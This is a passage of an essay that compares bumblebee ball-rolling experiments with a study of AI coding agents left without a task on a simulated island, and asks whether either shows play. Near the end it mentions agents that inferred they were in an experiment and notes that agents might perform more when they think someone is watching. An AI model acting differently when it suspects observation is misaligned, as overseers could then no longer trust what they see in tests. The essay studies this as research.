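The small difference before the first roll could easily be due to chance, but the later difference is hard to explain that way (p < 0.001). The fixed balls had the same colours and shape as the loose ones, so a bee that only wanted to be near balls had no reason to prefer the loose ones. The bees seem to have returned at least partly to roll them.

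Another experiment tested whether rolling was rewarding in itself. For two days, 42 female bees reached their food through a coloured chamber. The researchers alternated between a yellow chamber and a blue one every 20 minutes, and put loose balls in only one of them. Each bee then chose between the two chambers, which were now empty and had entrances that hid the inside. The bees preferred yellow overall, but they were more likely to choose a colour if they had found balls there (p = 0.026).

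Animals tend to prefer places where something rewarding has happened to them, and researchers have used this preference to show that rats find social play rewarding. But the bees were choosing between a chamber that had held movable balls and one that had been empty. They may have learnt to prefer a chamber with objects in it, whether or not they could roll them. Putting fixed balls in the empty chamber would have ruled this out.

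### What else the bees might have been doing

The bees do not seem to have been looking for food. The balls never provided any, and the bees never bit them or extended their tongues as they do at flowers. A search should also have declined once the bees found that the balls held no food, but rolling increased for a few days before it declined. In females, rolling peaked early and then fell, while foraging continued to rise.

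The rolling also did not look like clearing debris, which bees do in their nests. The balls were well outside the nest, and the path to the food was already clear. The bees rolled balls in all directions, including towards the path, and often kept rolling after they reached a wall. Nor did the rolling look like mating, although male bumblebees hold on to females from above when they mate. Males handled the loose balls 528 times without showing the genital movements of mating, and all 16 mating attempts the researchers saw were with female bees.

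In a second experiment, researchers introduced balls to bees of different ages to test whether any bee will roll balls for a few days when they are new to it. Bees no more than three days old at the start rolled balls 11 times on average, and those at least ten days old did so 4 times (p = 0.02). Young bees evidently roll more, as the young of many mammals play more, and novelty alone can't explain the difference because the balls were new to both groups.

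The rolling also varied too much to resemble the pacing of a caged animal. Single rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds and covered 2 to 601 millimetres. The bees had plenty of food, and nobody handled them during the experiments, so stress is an unlikely cause. Galpayage Dona and colleagues admit they can't rule out that the laboratory gave the bees too little stimulation. If it did, the bees might have been rolling balls to relieve restlessness, and another way of relieving it might have satisfied them just as well.

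They also take the bees' failure to get faster with practice as a sign that the rolling wasn't goal-directed, but it shows only that the bees were probably not trying to roll balls quickly. The girl on the slide may get down no faster after an hour, but she is still trying to slide.

Ball rolling therefore meets Burghardt's criteria fairly well, and the fixed balls provide some evidence that the bees valued the activity. The evidence that they enjoyed it is weaker. Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest that rolling feels good to bees, but a bee could learn to prefer a colour through reinforcement without feeling anything.

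### Thirteen agents on an island

A coding assistant is a language model with software that lets it write and run programs. It normally waits for someone to give it a job. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave coding assistants a simulated body and no job. In the main experiment, thirteen separate agents, all running the model Claude Opus 4.7, each spent thirty hours on a simulated island. The researchers call each agent Eko.

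Each agent was alone on its island with platforms of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. It received a text description of where everything was, and it could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. The first message it received was "Begin". Every hour the researchers cleared the agent's conversation and reset the island, but the agent kept its notes and programs, including one memory file for past events and another for knowledge.

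The island had no score, but the agents didn't stay idle or repeat one activity for thirty hours. They built towers, climbed, made pictures out of cubes, and rolled the rock at cubes arranged like bowling pins. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, the highest point on the island. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, never got onto a raised platform, and spent most of its time on pictures. A few agents sometimes rested, answering each prompt to continue with a single full stop.

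### Four signatures of play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signatures of play, which only partly overlap with Burghardt's criteria. The first is a rule or challenge the agent invents. For example, Agent 1 built a monument it called "Cathedral", surrounded it with eight cubes, and set out to hop from cube to cube all the way round without touching the ground.

The second sign of play is repetition with variation. In each of 25 consecutive hours, agent 12 checked a list of the pictures it had already made and built one that wasn't on it. For example, after making an anchor, it made a sailboat to go with it.

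The third is make-believe. Agent 10 arranged twelve cubes as a clock face. When the real time reached 16:00, it walked to the four o'clock line and stood there as the hour hand.

The fourth signature is that the agent pursues an activity for its own sake, without being strongly attached to its goals. The most striking example is a juggling record. Agent 10 wrote a program to throw and catch two blocks in turn, and the program reported fifty successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. But a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The agent worked out that the program had been grabbing the blocks just after releasing them, so it cancelled the record. It tried again with a pause of 1.4 seconds, which was too short. With a pause of 2.4 seconds, it completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

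Refusing a shortcut, as the agent seemed to do when it gave up its record, is compatible with wanting to win. A tennis player who wants to beat her opponent refuses a forfeit because she thinks it doesn't count. The agent may also have been following its instructions, which were to correct any belief in its knowledge file as soon as something disproved it, and to label as verified only what it had tested. Conscientious record-keeping would therefore also explain why it cancelled the result and repeated the test.

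Another of their examples is harder to explain this way. Near the end of an hour, agent 1 noticed 25 blocks scattered over a plain from its earlier throws. It called them an "accidental stone forest", noted that they would be gone in the next session, and took a walk through them. Its instructions gave it no particular reason to do this.

### Comparing the models

Cloos and colleagues used a language model as a judge to find episodes of play in the agents' transcripts and memory files. Each episode had to include some action on the island, not just talk. They also ran five agents with GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6, each in a different coding assistant but with the same instructions.

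| Model | Runs | Episodes | Episodes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 495 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 75 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 112 | 22 |

The agents with the other two models also did a narrower range of things. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground. The differences may come partly from the coding assistants, because each adds its own instructions and tools.

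In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 rated the first ten hours of runs with three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, from transcripts without the models' names. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 on every signature, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. But these scores are totals, so they depend on how much an agent did. Ten episodes rated 60 add up to 600 and two add up to 120, although each episode is equally playful.

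The judge also didn't measure whether an agent acted for the sake of the activity. For the fourth signature, it was told to look for episodes in which an agent changed, dropped or reinterpreted a goal it had set itself. In the version for comparing the Claude models, the judge was asked about flexible self-direction. But an agent can change its goal while still pursuing a further end, as when a cook who only wants dinner finds she has no eggs and makes soup instead of an omelette.

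Some of the episodes in the catalogue don't look much like play. In one, agent 1 found an error in its notes about the simulator's clock, then repeated its measurements of walking speed and jump height to check them. People can measure things for fun, but this might equally have been maintenance. It would help to know how many episodes the same judge finds in transcripts of agents doing an assigned job.

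### What the agents learnt

The researchers then gave the thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents four tasks that they had not known about during their thirty hours. Thirteen new agents with empty memory files did the same tasks. Each agent had an hour per task.

| Task | After thirty hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 (62%) built more than two | 2 of 13 (15%) built more than two |
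| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | about the same | about the same |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five, so an agent that wants a third has to make more cubes. It can do so by throwing the rock hard, because a heavy impact produces new cubes. Almost all the experienced agents had discovered this. When the researchers erased every mention of this method from agent 2's memory files, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two, and its results on the other tasks didn't change.

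Some of what the agents learnt was false. Agent 7 had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted that belief.

Six agents discovered that a block goes much higher if the agent throws it while rising in a jump, because the block picks up some of the agent's own speed. The researchers didn't know about this rule, which another coding assistant had added to the simulator while writing the island's code. Agent 1 had seen a block reach a height of 19.55 when it threw from a standing position and 32.24 when it threw on the way up. It predicted that a block thrown on the way down would not go as high as the one thrown from standing, and that block reached 16.27.

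Cloos and colleagues argue that agents which learn to do new things in an unfamiliar world can't just be replaying examples from their training. That seems right, but an agent can imitate a curious character and still learn from what happens, just as an actor who really juggles in a circus film gets better at juggling. The results also concern the activity's effect, not its motive. The comparison agents had no experience at all, so the tests can't show whether thirty hours of assigned practice would have taught less than thirty hours of free activity.

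### How far the set-up invited the behaviour

The agents had no assigned task, but each had a file called SOUL.md that described the agent as loving to explore and learn, and included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." In one caption, Cloos and colleagues write that they "ask it to be curious and to explore", which seems very close to assigning a task.

To test the effect of the persona file, they ran five more Claude Opus 4.7 agents without it and with much shorter instructions. The range of activities showed no clear difference, so the persona probably isn't what made the agents build and climb. It wasn't sufficient either, as the GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents had the same file and did much less.

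However, this comparison didn't test for the four signatures of play. It used a list of activities such as towers, climbing and drawing, and the catalogue of 682 episodes doesn't cover these five runs. Without the persona, an agent could build as many towers but invent fewer rules or pretend less often. The same judge could look for the signatures in the transcripts of those runs.

The five agents also kept the other parts of the set-up, including the automatic message sent whenever an agent stopped: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The researchers sent it because the models frequently ended their turn and waited for a user. An obliging assistant might take the message as a request to find something to do. It didn't force the agents to play, since some answered with full stops, but it weakens the claim that they started the activities themselves.

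The hourly resets may also have mattered. Without them, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Each reset gave an agent an empty plain and a list of what it had done before, which would naturally prompt it to make something different. Agent 12's 25 pictures might be due as much to that routine as to any liking for variety.

Burghardt's criteria are less helpful here than with bees. Nothing on the island can feed, harm or exhaust an agent, so everything it does is useless for survival and done without hunger or fear. The first and fifth criteria therefore exclude almost nothing. The third is hard to apply because the agent has no serious behaviour on the island to compare with its play. Identifying play therefore depends mostly on the second criterion, spontaneity, and the prompts make it uncertain whether the agents met it.

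Finally, the models had learnt from human writing, which is full of games and of characters who explore islands. Basketball, bowling and a heart-shaped memorial to a lost ring are human ideas. Play can be real even if its ideas are borrowed, since children also learn games from others. But a language model can continue a story about a playful character without valuing anything the character does. This explanation doesn't apply to the bees that rolled wooden balls, because bees don't learn from stories.

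### Other agents without a task

In other studies, agents without a task behaved differently, perhaps because they had different surroundings. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents that ran for long periods with no outside task and with feedback from their own earlier output. Some organised and built projects, some investigated themselves methodically, and others developed philosophical ideas.

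These patterns recurred across models and runs. The study attributes them mainly to training data and the design of the agents, and does not take them as signs of self-awareness. Such steady habits could help predict what an agent will do when its instructions run out, but they needn't be play. An agent that starts a project whenever it has no orders may be doing what it expects a user would want.

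Cloos and colleagues compare their work with a 2025 study by Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. The agent in that study had a workspace of files instead of a body. Its prompts told it to propose tasks for itself, so it is weaker evidence that an agent will set its own goals unasked. The Eko agents received no such instruction, although "whatever you want to do" comes fairly close.

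*Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) proposes societies of agents with no outside rewards, driven by curiosity alone. The title refers to the Taoist idea of action through non-action. Such a society might produce a great variety of behaviour, but a designer who makes agents curious has already given them a motive. Observers would still need to find out whether the agents valued exploring for its own sake or only for what they got from it.

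### Testing for obedience

The simplest test is to withdraw the request. Researchers could remove the persona file and replace the automatic message with one saying that nobody needs anything more and the agent is free to stop. Stopping would have to be as easy as continuing. An agent that had been acting only to please someone would then have no reason to continue.

Carrying on would be better evidence than stopping, just as refusing the free cable car was better evidence than accepting it. Testing this by giving the agent a file that describes it as placid would be a mistake, because such a description can work as an order, and the girl on the slide would also sit still if her mother told her to.

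The bee experiments suggest another test. Suppose agents have a routine job, such as carrying ten cubes to a platform, and can spend the rest of each hour on either of two islands with meaningless names. The cubes are loose on one island and fixed on the other. After the agents have tried both, the researchers make the island with loose cubes take longer to reach and let the agents choose. An agent that only wants to comply has no reason to make the longer trip if the instructions treat both islands alike. The extra time an agent is willing to travel would also be a rough measure of how much it values what it does there.

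### Testing for imitation

An agent that imitates a curious character would probably choose the loose cubes too. Researchers could instruct one group of agents to act as if they were playing, give another group no such instruction, and show a judge both sets of transcripts. If the judge found as many signatures in the first group as in the second, researchers could not use the signatures alone to distinguish play from a performance of it.

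The judge should also see some runs without the agents' writing. Cloos and colleagues required action on the island but let the judge use what the agents wrote to interpret it. Without that text, hopping round a ring of cubes would still look odd and purposeful, but standing at four o'clock would just look like standing still.

The shortcut test could help show whether an agent values an activity or mainly the record of it. An agent about to bowl could be allowed to add a convincing account of the game to its memory file, saying that it had already knocked down the pins. An agent that mainly wants a record of a playful life would then have no need to bowl, but one that values bowling should still want to. The offer would have to leave out the usual instruction to keep honest records, because an agent might otherwise refuse just to follow that instruction.

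Agent 12 came close to a natural version of this test when it wrote a program to lay out a Christmas tree in cubes. This might mean it wanted the tree rather than the work of arranging it. But the program still moved the agent's body and placed the cubes one at a time, and writing it may have been part of the fun. A better test would offer a command that made the finished tree appear at once.

Researchers could also vary whether the agent seems to have an audience. In early runs, before they were properly isolated, some agents inferred from nearby folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. If agents play less when they have good reason to think nobody will read their transcripts, they are probably at least partly performing.

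No set of tests can rule out an imitation that is perfect in every situation. But suppose an agent kept bowling after a dismissal, without an audience and even when it had to give something up to do so, and chose bowling over a ready-made record. We could predict its behaviour well by assuming that it valued bowling. Calling the behaviour "only imitation" would not change those predictions, though it might still be a claim about what the agent feels or how it works inside.

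Training a model on text without descriptions of play would be a more direct way to study the influence of human stories. This would be expensive, and people mention games so often that some references would remain. Such a model would be unlikely to set up ten cubes and call it bowling, but it might still throw the rock at the cubes, then stand them up and throw it again.
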